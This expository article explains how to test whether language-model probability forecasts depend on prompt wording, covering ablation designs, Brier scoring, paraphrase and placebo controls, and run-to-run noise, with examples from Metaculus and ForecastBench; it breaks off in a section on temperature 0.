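# How much language-model forecasts depend on the prompt, and when a default prompt is justified

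## Forecasts, prompts and what an ablation tests

A language model makes a forecast when someone asks it for the probability of a future event. The prompt contains the question and may also include background, recent news, advice on how to reason and instructions for formatting the answer. Researchers usually choose one default prompt, use it for every question, and report the resulting probabilities as the model's forecasts.

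A different prompt might have produced different forecasts. Researchers test this with a prompt ablation, in which they remove, add or reword parts of the default prompt, put the same questions to the same model again, and compare the answers. Each changed version is a prompt variant. The comparison is complicated because the answers from two prompts can agree in one respect and differ in another.

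### One question from start to finish

Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* analyzes a tournament that the forecasting platform ran in early 2026 for bots, programs that forecast with language models. One question was whether the AI company Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026. Metaculus entered 65 bots of its own, nearly all built on different models, and gave them all the same prompt.

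Each bot generally began with an internet search. It then filled in a template of about 30 lines with the question, a paragraph of background, the exact conditions for a Yes, the fine print, a summary of the news and the date. In the template, the model is a professional forecaster in a job interview. It has to write notes on the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one way the answer could be No and one way it could be Yes. The last line of its reply has to be a percentage.

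The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of Yes and the outcome, coded as 1 for Yes or 0 for No. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If a model forecasts 40% and the question resolves Yes, its score is (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36.

One score means little, since an event with a 40% chance happens four times in ten. So researchers average scores over many questions. Suppose the same model also gave 20% to an event that did not happen and 90% to one that did. The three squared errors are 0.36, 0.04 and 0.01, and their mean is 0.137. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gives as the score of an uninformed forecast.

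A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, though. A third of the yes-or-no questions in the Metaculus tournament resolved Yes, so a bot that answered 33% to all of them would have had perfect calibration and a Brier score of about 0.22, not much better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

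### The parts of a prompt

The Metaculus template has eight parts, and most forecasting prompts use some of them. The table compares it with a sparser prompt from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects forecasts from models and people on questions whose answers aren't yet known. The sparser prompt is "zero-shot", which here means the model must give its number without writing out any reasoning. It mentions superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies them.

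| Part | Metaculus bot prompt | Karger and colleagues, zero-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Professional forecaster in a job interview | Expert superforecaster who knows Tetlock's work |
| Question | Yes | Yes |
| Background | One paragraph | Yes, where available |
| Resolution criteria | Conditions and fine print, with a note that events have not yet met them | Conditions |
| Retrieved news | Many paragraphs, introduced as a research assistant's findings | None |
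| Date | Today's date | The date the question closes |
| Reasoning instructions | Four notes, plus a reminder to give the status quo extra weight | None, except to fall back on the base rate if unable to answer |
| Answer format | A percentage on the last line | A number from 0 to 1 between asterisks |

Resolution criteria are the rules for what counts as a Yes. The base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened before.

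Some sentences in a prompt don't fit neatly under one label. Metaculus' reminder about the status quo is an instruction, but the reason it gives, that the world mostly changes slowly, is a claim about the world. The note that events have not yet met the criteria looks like boilerplate but contains news. Anyone who plans to delete "just the instructions" has to decide whether such sentences count as instructions.

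The cleanest kind of ablation changes one part of the prompt and keeps everything else fixed. For example, a researcher might delete the status quo reminder and run all the questions again. If the model now gives the Anthropic question 55% instead of 40%, the forecast shift is 15 percentage points, and the Brier score on that question falls from 0.36 to about 0.20. This is no evidence that the reminder did harm, because the outcome happened to be Yes and anything that raised the forecast would have looked like an improvement. The model might also have given a different number the second time with no change to the prompt, which is one reason to forecast five times and submit a combined answer, as the Metaculus bots do.

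Published benchmarks sometimes contain ablations that aren't labelled as such. In 2024, Karger and colleagues ran 17 models, all long since superseded, under several prompts, including the zero-shot prompt in the table, a seven-step "scratchpad" prompt, and the scratchpad prompt with news articles added. Under the scratchpad prompt, the model restates the question, lists reasons for No and for Yes, rates their strength, gives a first probability, checks it for over- or underconfidence, and then answers. On the questions that people had also answered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.150 with the zero-shot prompt, 0.136 with the scratchpad, and 0.139 with the scratchpad and news.

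Adding news changed only one part of the prompt, so the 0.003 difference, which is tiny and in the wrong direction, reflects the effect of the news, or at least of the articles this search system found. Going from zero-shot to scratchpad changed several things at once. The scratchpad prompt dropped the opening sentence about the role and added seven steps, the fourth of which included a request to think like a superforecaster. The limit on the length of the reply also rose from 50 tokens (word fragments) to 1,300. The 0.014 improvement is therefore the combined effect of all these changes. But GPT-4 Turbo did slightly worse with the scratchpad, at 0.154 against 0.149.

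### Three kinds of stability

Changing the prompt can change the probability for each question, the average accuracy over all the questions, or the conclusion that someone draws, such as a ranking of models or a statement that "models put this risk at 10%". People who call forecasts "robust to the prompt" often don't say which of these they mean.

A prompt can change a model's probabilities without changing its average accuracy. In the three-question example, the model gave 40%, 20% and 90%. If a prompt variant gave 60%, 40% and 70% instead, every forecast would move by 20 points. The squared errors would be 0.16, 0.16 and 0.09, which still add up to 0.41, so the Brier score would still be 0.137. A study that reported only the average score would show no effect of the prompt.

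The numbers in that example are rigged, but the Brier score does tend to hide shifts, and a line of algebra shows why. If an event has a true chance *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The *p*(1 − *p*) term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster has no influence on it. The other term is the squared difference between the forecast and the true chance, so moderate mistakes add very little to the score. If the true chance is 10%, a forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.09 and a forecast of 20% has an expected score of 0.10. Someone deciding whether to buy insurance would care a great deal about that doubling of the forecast, but a score difference of 0.01 is easy to miss on a few hundred questions. Equal Brier scores under two prompts are therefore weak evidence that the prompts give the same forecasts.

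A prompt can also change a model's accuracy without changing a study's conclusion. In the 2024 results, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 0.122 and 0.150, depending on the prompt and on whether it included a human crowd's forecast where one existed. Despite that wide range, the main finding that the superforecasters beat every model held under every prompt Karger and colleagues tried.

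A ranking of models is more sensitive to the prompt than a comparison between models and people, because the models' scores are closer to each other than to the people's. When the prompts included crowd forecasts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly led GPT-4 Turbo with the scratchpad prompt, 0.122 to 0.150, but trailed slightly with the zero-shot prompt, 0.131 to 0.128.

The reversal rests on a gap of only 0.003 over 200 questions. Karger and colleagues also scored the models on a set of 1,000 questions, half of them about combinations of two events. On that set, Claude's zero-shot entry came tenth and GPT-4 Turbo's dropped out of the top ten. The reversal may well have been luck. Still, the case shows that when two models are nearly level, a prompt effect too small to matter for accuracy can change which one ranks higher.

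A claim such as "models put this risk at 10%" reports the forecast itself, whether a single probability or an average of several, so any shift in the forecast directly changes the conclusion. If the event is decades away, there is no outcome yet from which to calculate a Brier score, so average accuracy can't be measured.

### Where AI forecasting stands in late 2026

This mattered less when models were plainly worse than people. In 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without help from a crowd, trailed the superforecasters by 0.040. That was nearly three times the difference between its scratchpad and zero-shot scores, so switching prompts could not have closed the gap. The gap has since shrunk enough that a prompt effect as large as the one in 2024 could determine whether models or superforecasters are ahead.

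*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reports that several systems matched the superforecasters in July 2026. The best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median (p = 0.41), and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were close. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from them to compare them with newer systems, and it concedes that this becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

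Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some of the questions that supposedly require judgment can be answered from sports databases or climate records, and that the top systems may partly be repackaging prices from prediction markets. Good Judgment offers human forecasting to decision-makers, so it is hardly neutral, but both points are worth checking.

Metaculus compares people and bots on the same questions in the same season, which avoids the problem of the old baseline. Wilson (2026) reports the latest round in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. When a question resolves Yes, the professionals' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of their probability divided by the bots'. They would score 0.26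 if they gave Yes a probability of 50.13% and the bots gave it 50%.

In spring 2026 the professionals led the bots by 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. The difference is not statistically significant, but the interval is too wide to show a tie. The best people also still have an edge individually. Wilson reports that professionals took the top four places in the summer, though only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

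Some observers make claims that go beyond these figures. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. He makes an exception for questions about AI itself, where both people and machines have kept underestimating progress. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, having argued a year earlier that they could not compete. The essay describes the recent tournaments as more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

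The top systems, however, are scaffolds, which are programs built around a model that may contain many prompts. Cassi's generates sub-questions and search queries, filters what it finds, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. Metaculus' own bots are simpler and share one template. The best of them won the bot tournament in the first quarter of 2025, but by spring 2026 the best came 18th out of 173. So the evidence for parity with skilled humans, as far as it goes, comes from scaffolds, and a study that asks a model for a probability with one prompt can't assume the same performance. Alexander puts general-purpose models about six months behind the specialized systems.

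A single prompt is still widely used, partly because it makes models easy to compare. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a leaderboard that runs every major model on a fixed prompt and ranks the models as the questions resolve. In the spring, GPT-5.1 came first among the 65 bots with an average score of 11.3, ahead of Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 8.9, both on high reasoning settings. Metaculus would not call GPT-5.1 the best because the lead was so small, and added that the standard prompt may have suited some models better than others.

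## Choosing which parts of the prompt to vary

Metaculus could find out whether its template favors some models by changing the template and running the questions again. It would first have to decide how each change should affect the forecasts. Adding a few blank lines shouldn't change the probabilities, but replacing the news summary with one that reports the opposite should. Either result going wrong would indicate a problem with the models, and a failure to respond to the reversed news would be much more serious.

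### Which changes ought to move a forecast

Paraphrasing a prompt or changing its layout adds no information about the event and doesn't change the question. The forecast should therefore stay the same, apart from run-to-run noise, and any larger shift is a fault. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues compared four methods of making models less sensitive to changes as small as punctuation, using 8 models and 52 tasks.

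New evidence and changed deadlines should move the forecast. If the deadline in a question about a court ruling moves from June 30 to December 31, every ruling that would count for June also counts for December, so the probability must not fall and should usually rise. This is an easy way to check whether the forecast reflects the question at all, but it only works for questions about whether something will happen by a deadline. The Anthropic question in the Metaculus tournament was about the company's status on one particular day. A government can lift a designation, so a later date could move the probability either way.

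People can reasonably disagree about whether roles and advice on method should affect a forecast. "You are a superforecaster" contains no evidence about the event, which suggests that it should not change the forecast. But a model has learned from careless pundits as well as careful forecasters, and the sentence may lead it to imitate the careful ones. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) take the first view in *Much Ado about Prompting*, a study of how models sort text messages into categories. They class roles with layout and wording as "surface variations".

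An instruction to start from base rates is harder to classify. It might help a forecaster a lot, but only one who doesn't already start from them. If the instruction changes a model's forecast, that shows how the model behaves with the instruction, but we need outcomes to tell whether the forecast improved.

Sensitivity to a prompt change is a fault only when the change should not have affected the forecast. A study that averages over every kind of change can't separate faults from correct responses. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, had a model rewrite each of 12,000 instructions ten times, using five strategies that they describe as semantically equivalent. Some of the rewrites are plain paraphrases. Others add typos or unrelated trivia, and some insert conditional clauses or hedges such as "roughly". In a forecasting question, a hedge can change what counts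 as a Yes. Inflation "above 3%" and inflation "roughly above 3%" are different events, so a model can correctly give them different probabilities.

Their main finding is that instructions with higher average scores also had less variation in their scores across the eleven versions (R² = 0.70), and that the stable instructions typically used specific technical terms and explicit directives. This is consistent with other studies of vague prompts. But another model assigned the scores on a scale of 1 to 100, and scores near the top have little room to vary, so part of the correlation may be a ceiling effect.

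### Rewordings that imply an answer

Some rewordings look like paraphrases but hint at an answer. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from such rewordings, with 54,756 questions about 756 situations in law, finance, medicine and simulated robotics. The paper tests nine open models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

In one of the legal items, somebody wants to file a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks whom to name in the suit. The correct label is "courts". Every version of the prompt gives the same facts of the case. The neutral version offers four labels to choose from. Other versions name the correct label ("Is this a courts question?") or a wrong one ("Is this a consumer question?"), and some also mention a fact from the story that seems to support the named label.

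On the multiple-choice items, the models got 55% to 62% right when the question was neutral, 70% to 90% when it named the correct option, and 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one. Unlike the other models, Mistral 24B and Phi-4 did one or two points better when the question named a wrong option than when it was neutral.

The harm came mostly from naming a wrong answer in the question. When the question did this, accuracy ranged from 28% to 61%. When the question was neutral and only the attached fact suggested a wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 67% to 85%, above the neutral baseline. Perhaps any reminder of the facts helped a little.

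Most forecasting questions are yes-or-no questions, and Kim and colleagues point out that these have no neutral form, because the question has to name one of the two answers. For example, "Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk?" names the Yes outcome. Rewording can't remove this lean, but it is easy to measure by asking the question and its negation and checking whether the two probabilities add up to 100%. If a model gives 40% to "will be" and 70% to "will not be", the second answer implies 30% for "will be", so the choice of form changes the forecast by 10 points.

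The benchmark also has a stricter score, which counts a situation only if the model answers every version of it correctly. On the yes-or-no items the models averaged 52% to 61%, but none of them got every version of any situation right. This score is hard to earn because each situation has about 63 versions. A model that was right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would still pass only about 15% of situations. These models also had to answer within eight tokens, which left no room to reason, so the result may not apply to a model that writes out its reasoning before forecasting.

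### Prompts that don't say enough

A model can also be sensitive to wording because the prompt doesn't state the task clearly. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that much of the sensitivity in the literature has this cause. They compared minimal prompts with instruction prompts on seven datasets, three for classifying text and four of multiple-choice questions. For judging a film review, a minimal prompt is just the review followed by a fragment such as "Overall, my feedback to the film is", while an instruction prompt asks for the sentiment and lists the permitted answers, negative and positive. They used ten prompts of each format on five models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

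On the multiple-choice datasets, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 percentage points across the minimal prompts but by only 2 to 3 across the instruction prompts. The main benefit of instructions was this consistency, since they raised average accuracy by only about 3 points.

The mechanism is visible in the models' next-word probabilities. To score an answer, the researchers looked up the probability of each permitted label and took the largest. After a minimal prompt, those probabilities were between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, because the model predicted an entirely different continuation. Picking the largest of such tiny numbers is close to arbitrary, and a slight rewording can change which label is chosen.

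On a dataset of news topics, every model did better with the minimal prompts than with instructions. Two of the smaller or older models often did worse with instructions on the other classification datasets too. Adding two worked examples per label reduced the sensitivity more reliably. Pecher and colleagues rewrote whole prompts each time, so their results don't show how much changing a single word matters.

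Çelebi and Penczynski extend the comparison to newer models and much longer prompts. They note that the clear prompts in the earlier study were about 25 words long, while theirs, which were codebooks for human annotators, were 1,000 to 1,500 words long. With one-line definitions, changing the layout significantly changed the accuracy of their smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, in 6 of 12 comparisons, raising it in four and lowering it in two. With the full codebook, changing the layout had no significant effect on that model's accuracy in any comparison. For GPT 5.4, the number of significant changes fell from 3 with one-line definitions to 1 with the full codebook.

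Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *What Prompts Don't Say* that models correctly infer unstated requirements 41.1% of the time, and that underspecified prompts are twice as likely to get worse when the model or the prompt changes. But specifying every requirement did not consistently help, because requirements can conflict and models can follow only a limited number of them.

The most damaging omissions from a forecasting prompt are the resolution criteria and the date. A model that sees only "Will Anthropic be a supply chain risk?" has to guess whose opinion counts and when, and different wordings may lead it to different guesses. The resulting difference in its answers is weak evidence of how it forecasts. Anyone testing paraphrases should therefore keep the criteria in every version.

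I expect full specification to help less in forecasting than in classification, though. A good definition of "promise" usually settles whether a message contains one, but even perfect resolution criteria leave the outcome uncertain, and the prompt's wording may still affect the forecast.

### Removing or adding one part at a time

The simplest design is to delete one part of the default prompt at a time, restoring it before deleting the next. This shows whether each part is necessary, which is what someone defending a default prompt usually wants to know.

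Deleting part of a prompt can have a large effect simply because it changes the task. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example with a small arithmetic problem about how long workers need to finish a puzzle. With the full prompt, the model answered 1 all five times. After the researchers deleted the instruction to convert the units, it answered 60 four times and 30 once, mostly because it was now reporting the result in minutes, which was reasonable given the new prompt. A small effect, in turn, doesn't prove that the deleted part was useless. When the researchers deleted the size of the puzzle and the workers' speeds, four of the five answers were still 1, but only because the model was guessing and its guess happened to match.

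Another weakness appears when two parts do the same job. Imagine a question about a rare event and a default prompt with both an instruction to start from base rates and a reminder that the status quo usually persists. Suppose that either one is enough to bring the forecast down:

| | No base-rate instruction | Base-rate instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No status quo reminder | 30% | 15% |
| Status quo reminder | 15% | 15% |

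Deleting either the reminder or the instruction from the full prompt leaves the forecast at 15%, but deleting both doubles it to 30%. A researcher who tests only single deletions would report that neither part matters, and someone relying on that report might delete both to simplify the prompt.

This happens with real prompts. In one of Çelebi and Penczynski's tasks, GPT 5.4 had to judge how many steps ahead a player in a voting game was thinking. With a bare prompt, it agreed with the human annotators on 47.4% of the messages. Adding the full definitions and background raised agreement to 81.3%, adding only worked examples raised it to 84.8%, and adding both raised it to 84.0%. Deleting the examples from the complete prompt would lower agreement by 2.6 points, and deleting the definitions and background would raise it by 0.8, but neither difference is statistically significant. Deleting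 both would lower agreement by more than 36 points.

Adding one part at a time to a bare prompt would have revealed this, since each part has a large effect on its own. But that design misses parts that only work together. In the same task, a description of the experiment hurt or barely helped when the definitions were short, but helped once the prompt also explained the theory behind the categories. A bare prompt is also likely to be underspecified, so a part may look valuable only because it's the first to tell the model what to do.

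Researchers who delete one part of a prompt at a time can learn more by adding one prompt with all the parts deleted. If the parts act independently, the combined effect should equal the sum of the separate effects. A much larger combined effect suggests that some parts substitute for each other. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses a similar design on news articles. For 354 forecasting questions, the researchers removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 comparisons, and also ran each question with no articles. The no-article prompt is useful because two articles often report the same event, so removing only one may have little effect. The researchers averaged three answers per prompt and compared the shifts with ordinary sampling variation.

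Without such a comparison, it's easy to read too much into small differences. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) prompted a model to combine forecasts from a European Central Bank survey, with instructions to weight forecasters by past accuracy, correct for lags and strengthen trends. With each instruction removed in turn, the estimated reductions in log forecast error were 0.041, 0.030 and 0.028. The paper concludes that the ablation validates its prompt and that removing the trend instruction gave the weakest results. But the three estimates differ by at most 0.013, and the first has a standard error of 0.035.

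### Running every combination

A full factorial design runs every combination of the parts. With two parts, each coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent, the forecast is

*f* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₁₂*x*₁*x*₂.

The last term is the interaction, the amount by which one part changes the effect of the other. In the base-rate example, *b*₀ is 30, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are both −15, and the interaction is +15, because the second instruction has no further effect once the first is there. Deleting one part at a time can't reveal the +15, since it never tests the prompt with both parts removed.

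In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) asked two open models for 3 + 2. Before the question they placed one of seven instruction texts or none, and any subset of ten worked sums, five of them wrong, which makes 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts for one sum. The separate effects of the parts explained 72% of the variation in the score for one model and 77% for the other. The score was a probability read directly from the model, with no random sampling of answers, so most of the remaining quarter or so probably comes from combinations of parts.

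They also calculated Shapley values, which average a part's effect over all the prompts that could include it. In the base-rate example, each instruction lowers the forecast by 15 points when the other is absent and has no effect when the other is present, so each gets a value of −7.5. This divides the combined effect fairly, but neither instruction has an effect of −7.5 in any actual prompt. Averages from a factorial design always have this problem. They also include combinations that nobody would use, such as an instruction to subtract when adding, followed by five correct additions. A researcher who wants to defend a particular default prompt should also look at each part's effect in that prompt.

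Every added part doubles the number of combinations, but running half of them is often enough. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), which is about training models rather than prompting them, tested five changes with 16 of the 32 possible configurations. For a prompt with five removable parts, the standard half is the 16 prompts that contain one, three or all five of them (5 + 10 + 1). Running only this half makes some effects impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing. For example, an interaction between the role and the news can't be distinguished from an interaction among the other three parts. That's usually tolerable, because interactions among three parts tend to be small.

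When there are many more components, even half of them are too many to include in one prompt. In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) put the same small number of components in every prompt and choose the prompts so that all components appear about equally often, as do all pairs. This design is good for finding the few components that deserve a closer look, but it can't validate a default prompt with more components than the tested prompts, because no such prompt is ever run.

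A factorial design also requires parts that can vary independently. *Green Shielding* (2026) recommends avoiding factors that presuppose another factor, such as how confidently a user states a false belief, which is undefined if the user states none. The Metaculus template introduces its news as the work of a research assistant, which makes no sense without the news. An experiment should include or omit both together, or test the introduction separately, with the news always present.

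### Sampling paraphrases

Deleting parts of a prompt shows what those parts do, but it does not test the wording of the parts that remain. To test wording, researchers write or generate perhaps ten paraphrases of the whole prompt, run them all, and measure how much the forecasts vary. The set should include the original prompt. If its forecasts fall in the middle of the range, the default is at least typical, but if they fall at one end, the researcher may have happened to pick a favorable wording.

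The spread in forecasts depends on which paraphrases are tested. Ten rewrites by the same model may be so similar that the forecasts seem less sensitive to wording than they are. A rewrite that turns "by June 30" into "before June 30" moves the deadline by a day, so someone has to check the dates, thresholds and sources in each version by hand. Pecher and colleagues checked their model-written prompts for bias and discarded those that were too odd or too close to the examples.

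Translating a prompt into another language and back produces paraphrases that the researcher can't control. Çelebi and Penczynski did this through Turkish and German. When the prompt had no worked examples, the translation changed accuracy in sorting messages by less than a point in all four of their models. But individual answers can change while accuracy stays level, and forecasts can likewise change without affecting the Brier score.

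A set of paraphrases can't show which words changed the forecast, because each version differs from the others in many places. If the spread of forecasts is large, the next step is to change one phrase at a time.

### Using filler as a placebo

Deleting a paragraph also makes the prompt shorter and moves everything after it. To separate these effects from the loss of the content, a researcher can replace the paragraph with text of the same length that should not help the forecast.

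Michaelsson and Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Textual Context in LLM-Based Time Series Forecasting*, used such a placebo in predicting hourly bike rentals. They gave a model recent rental counts and a text describing the dates, weekdays and hours to be forecast. For the placebo, they shuffled the texts, so a Monday morning might get the description of a Saturday evening. With a 7-billion-parameter language model at its core, the forecasting model had a mean squared error of 0.433 without text, 0.356 with the right text and 0.424 with the shuffled text. Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement therefore depended on the text matching the data. With a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, the three errors were 0.372, 0.366 and 0.379, so the text hardly helped.

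The larger model was therefore worse than the smaller one until it got the right text, and part of the benefit may have come from fixing some other problem. The researchers also trained extra layers around the language model for each condition, so it could learn to ignore shuffled text. A model that only receives a prompt gets no such training.

Shuffled text has the right length and style, but it can be misleading rather than just uninformative. *PsyAgent* (2026) used mismatched personality profiles to keep prompt lengths almost identical, at an average of 513.92 tokens against 514.27. It acknowledges that these profiles may contradict the rest of the prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the content.

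Replacing part of a prompt with neutral filler avoids contradictions. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces a model's earlier replies in a conversation with either a short neutral text or the same text repeated to match the original length. Comparing the two replacements shows the effect of length, and comparing the long one with the original shows the effect of content. However, repeated text is unusual in a prompt and may have effects of its own.

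For a forecasting prompt, I would choose filler to suit the part it replaces. I would replace the news summary with one from an unrelated question, provided it doesn't bear on the event, and a reminder about the status quo with an equally long reminder about something harmless, such as spelling. Varying the prompt's length deliberately is even simpler. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) treats length, long or short, as a separate factor so that verbosity doesn't distort its estimates of the role's effect.

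Placebos may matter less with the strongest models. Çelebi and Penczynski found that adding irrelevant text to their codebooks had no significant effect on GPT 5.4, but did affect smaller models when the prompt had no worked examples.

### What five parts cost

Suppose a forecasting prompt like Metaculus' has five removable parts: the role, background, news, reasoning notes and status quo reminder. The question, resolution criteria, date and answer format always stay. With 100 questions, 3 models and 5 runs per question on each model, every version of the prompt requires 100 × 3 × 5 = 1,500 calls.

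| Design | Prompts | Calls | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one part at a time | 6 | 9,000 | Whether the default needs each part | Parts that substitute for each other |
| Add one part at a time | 6 | 9,000 | What each part does alone | Parts that only work together |
| Half of the combinations | 16 | 24,000 | Average effects and most interactions between two parts | The difference between some interactions |
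| All combinations | 32 | 48,000 | Every effect and interaction of the five parts | The effect of wording |
| Default and ten paraphrases | 11 | 16,500 | How much wording matters | Which words matter |
| Remove one part, then replace it with filler | 11 | 16,500 | Whether content or length matters | Parts that substitute for each other |

Removing the five parts one at a time takes six prompts because the default has to run as well. Except for adding one part at a time, every other design in the table also includes the default and can share that run, so combining designs often takes fewer prompts than the table suggests.

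In a factorial design, every call helps estimate the effect of all five parts. With all 32 combinations, half of the 48,000 calls include the news and half don't, so the estimate for the news compares 24,000 calls with 24,000. Removing one part at a time compares only 1,500 calls with 1,500. But the extra calls all concern the same 100 questions, and if those questions are unusual, running them more often won't correct for that.

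The full factorial is rarely the best use of money for someone who wants to defend a default prompt. Testing the default, the five single removals, the prompt with all five parts removed and ten paraphrases takes 17 prompts and 25,500 calls, and costs little more than half as much. The money saved can go to placebos, or to combinations of any parts that seem to substitute for each other. The full design makes more sense for someone who is building a prompt and doesn't yet know which parts belong in it.

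### What has to stay fixed

A comparison between two prompts is informative only to the extent that other conditions stay the same. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes this point about systems that predict series of numbers. If researchers remove the language model and also change how they prepare the data, they are testing a different system and learn little about what the language model contributed. Unintended changes are usually harder to notice when comparing prompts.

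The question should stay in the same position when other parts of the prompt change. Deleting a long news summary may move the question closer to the top, so the summary should be replaced with a placebo of equal length. Moving an instruction from the beginning to the end is itself a variant. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) tests this by placing the same instruction before the question, after it, or in a description of the model's persona.

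The answer format and the program that extracts the number should also stay the same. Çelebi and Penczynski varied almost everything in their prompts but kept the output instructions constant so that they could always extract the label the same way. If one variant asks for a percentage and another for a decimal, a reply of "1" could mean 1% or certainty.

All variants need the same token limit, high enough for the longest one, unlike in ForecastBench's comparison of zero-shot and scratchpad prompts. Some models reason before they write a visible answer, so their reasoning setting also needs to stay fixed.

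Search results are the hardest to control, because a model that runs its own searches may look for different things when its instructions change. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) compares ways of searching within a forecasting scaffold. The version in which the model guides the search was more accurate and needed far fewer searches, about 12 on average. That result is useful for judging the scaffold as a whole. Someone testing a single sentence in the prompt should save one set of search results per question and give it to every variant, because otherwise a difference in accuracy may come from the articles found rather than from the sentence.

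Finally, researchers need to decide how to handle refusals and unreadable answers before they see any results. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.10 on 90 easy questions and 0.30 on 10 hard ones, for an overall score of 0.12. If a new prompt makes it decline the hard questions and the analysis drops them, its score improves to 0.10 even though its forecasts on the easy questions are the same. The simplest remedy is to compare the two prompts only on questions the model answered under both, and to report how many it declined under each.

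## Separating the effect of a prompt from run-to-run noise

A model often gives different forecasts when it runs the same prompt twice, so two prompts will give different forecasts even when the question, token limit and search results are held constant. Before attributing a difference to the wording, an analyst has to know the noise floor, which is how far apart two runs of an unchanged prompt tend to be.

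### Measuring the noise floor

The analyst runs the default prompt several times on each question and calculates the standard deviation *s* of the answers. If the answers scatter normally around their mean, the average distance between two of them is

2*s*/√π ≈ 1.13*s*.

If each answer has a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two independent answers has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. If that difference is normally distributed, its average size is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, or about 1.13 × *s*.

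Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found an average *s* of 0.094 for one version of an agent that searches the web. Two single runs of that agent would differ by an average of 10.6 percentage points on the same question. If a researcher ran the agent once with each of two prompts and the forecasts differed by 10 points on average, that would be no evidence that the wording had an effect.

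Averaging several runs reduces the noise. The mean of *K* runs has a standard deviation of *s*/√*K*, so two five-run means from the same prompt differ by 4.7 points on average. Reducing that difference to 2 points would take about 28 runs of each prompt on every question.

Run-to-run noise varies a lot between models and tasks, so it's risky to borrow an estimate from another study. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), several models forecast whether phase 3 cancer trials would be completed, and the median standard deviation between runs was only about 2 points for every model. But the noise could differ widely from trial to trial. On a subset of 150 trials that each model forecast six times, DeepSeek gave the same forecast all six times for 43% of trials and jumped between 0 and 100 for 21%.

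The 1.13 rule does not hold for forecasts like these. If a model answers 0 half the time and 100 the other half, *s* is 50 points and the rule predicts an average distance of 56. The true average is 50, but any two runs are either 0 or 100 points apart.

Researchers can measure run-to-run noise by comparing the default prompt with itself, however the errors are distributed. They run the prompt ten times, split the runs at random into two groups of five, and compare the two groups' mean forecasts on each question. The average absolute difference shows how much the means differ through noise alone. A different prompt, also run five times, has to differ from the default by more than that to show an effect.

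Even when a prompt does have an effect, noise makes the shifts look larger than they are. Squared differences add up, so the noise can be subtracted:

average squared difference = average squared true shift + 2*s*²/*K*.

Suppose the five-run means under two prompts have a root-mean-square difference of 8 points, so the average squared difference is 0.08² = 0.0064. With a run-to-run standard deviation of *s* = 0.094, noise contributes 2 × 0.094²/5 = 0.0035 of that. The remaining 0.0029 corresponds to a typical true shift of about 5.4 points.

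A consistent shift in one direction is much easier to detect than a shift on an individual question, because random errors above and below the mean cancel when averaged across questions. Over 100 questions with one run per prompt, noise gives the average signed shift a standard error of 0.094 × √2/√100, or 1.3 points. A variant that raises every forecast by 4 points would be clear in the average, even though noise would hide its effect on any one question.

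### What temperature 0 hides

Some researchers try to avoid the noise by setting the model's temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs give nearly identical answers and *s* is close to zero. Any difference between two prompts' forecasts then looks like an effect of the wording.

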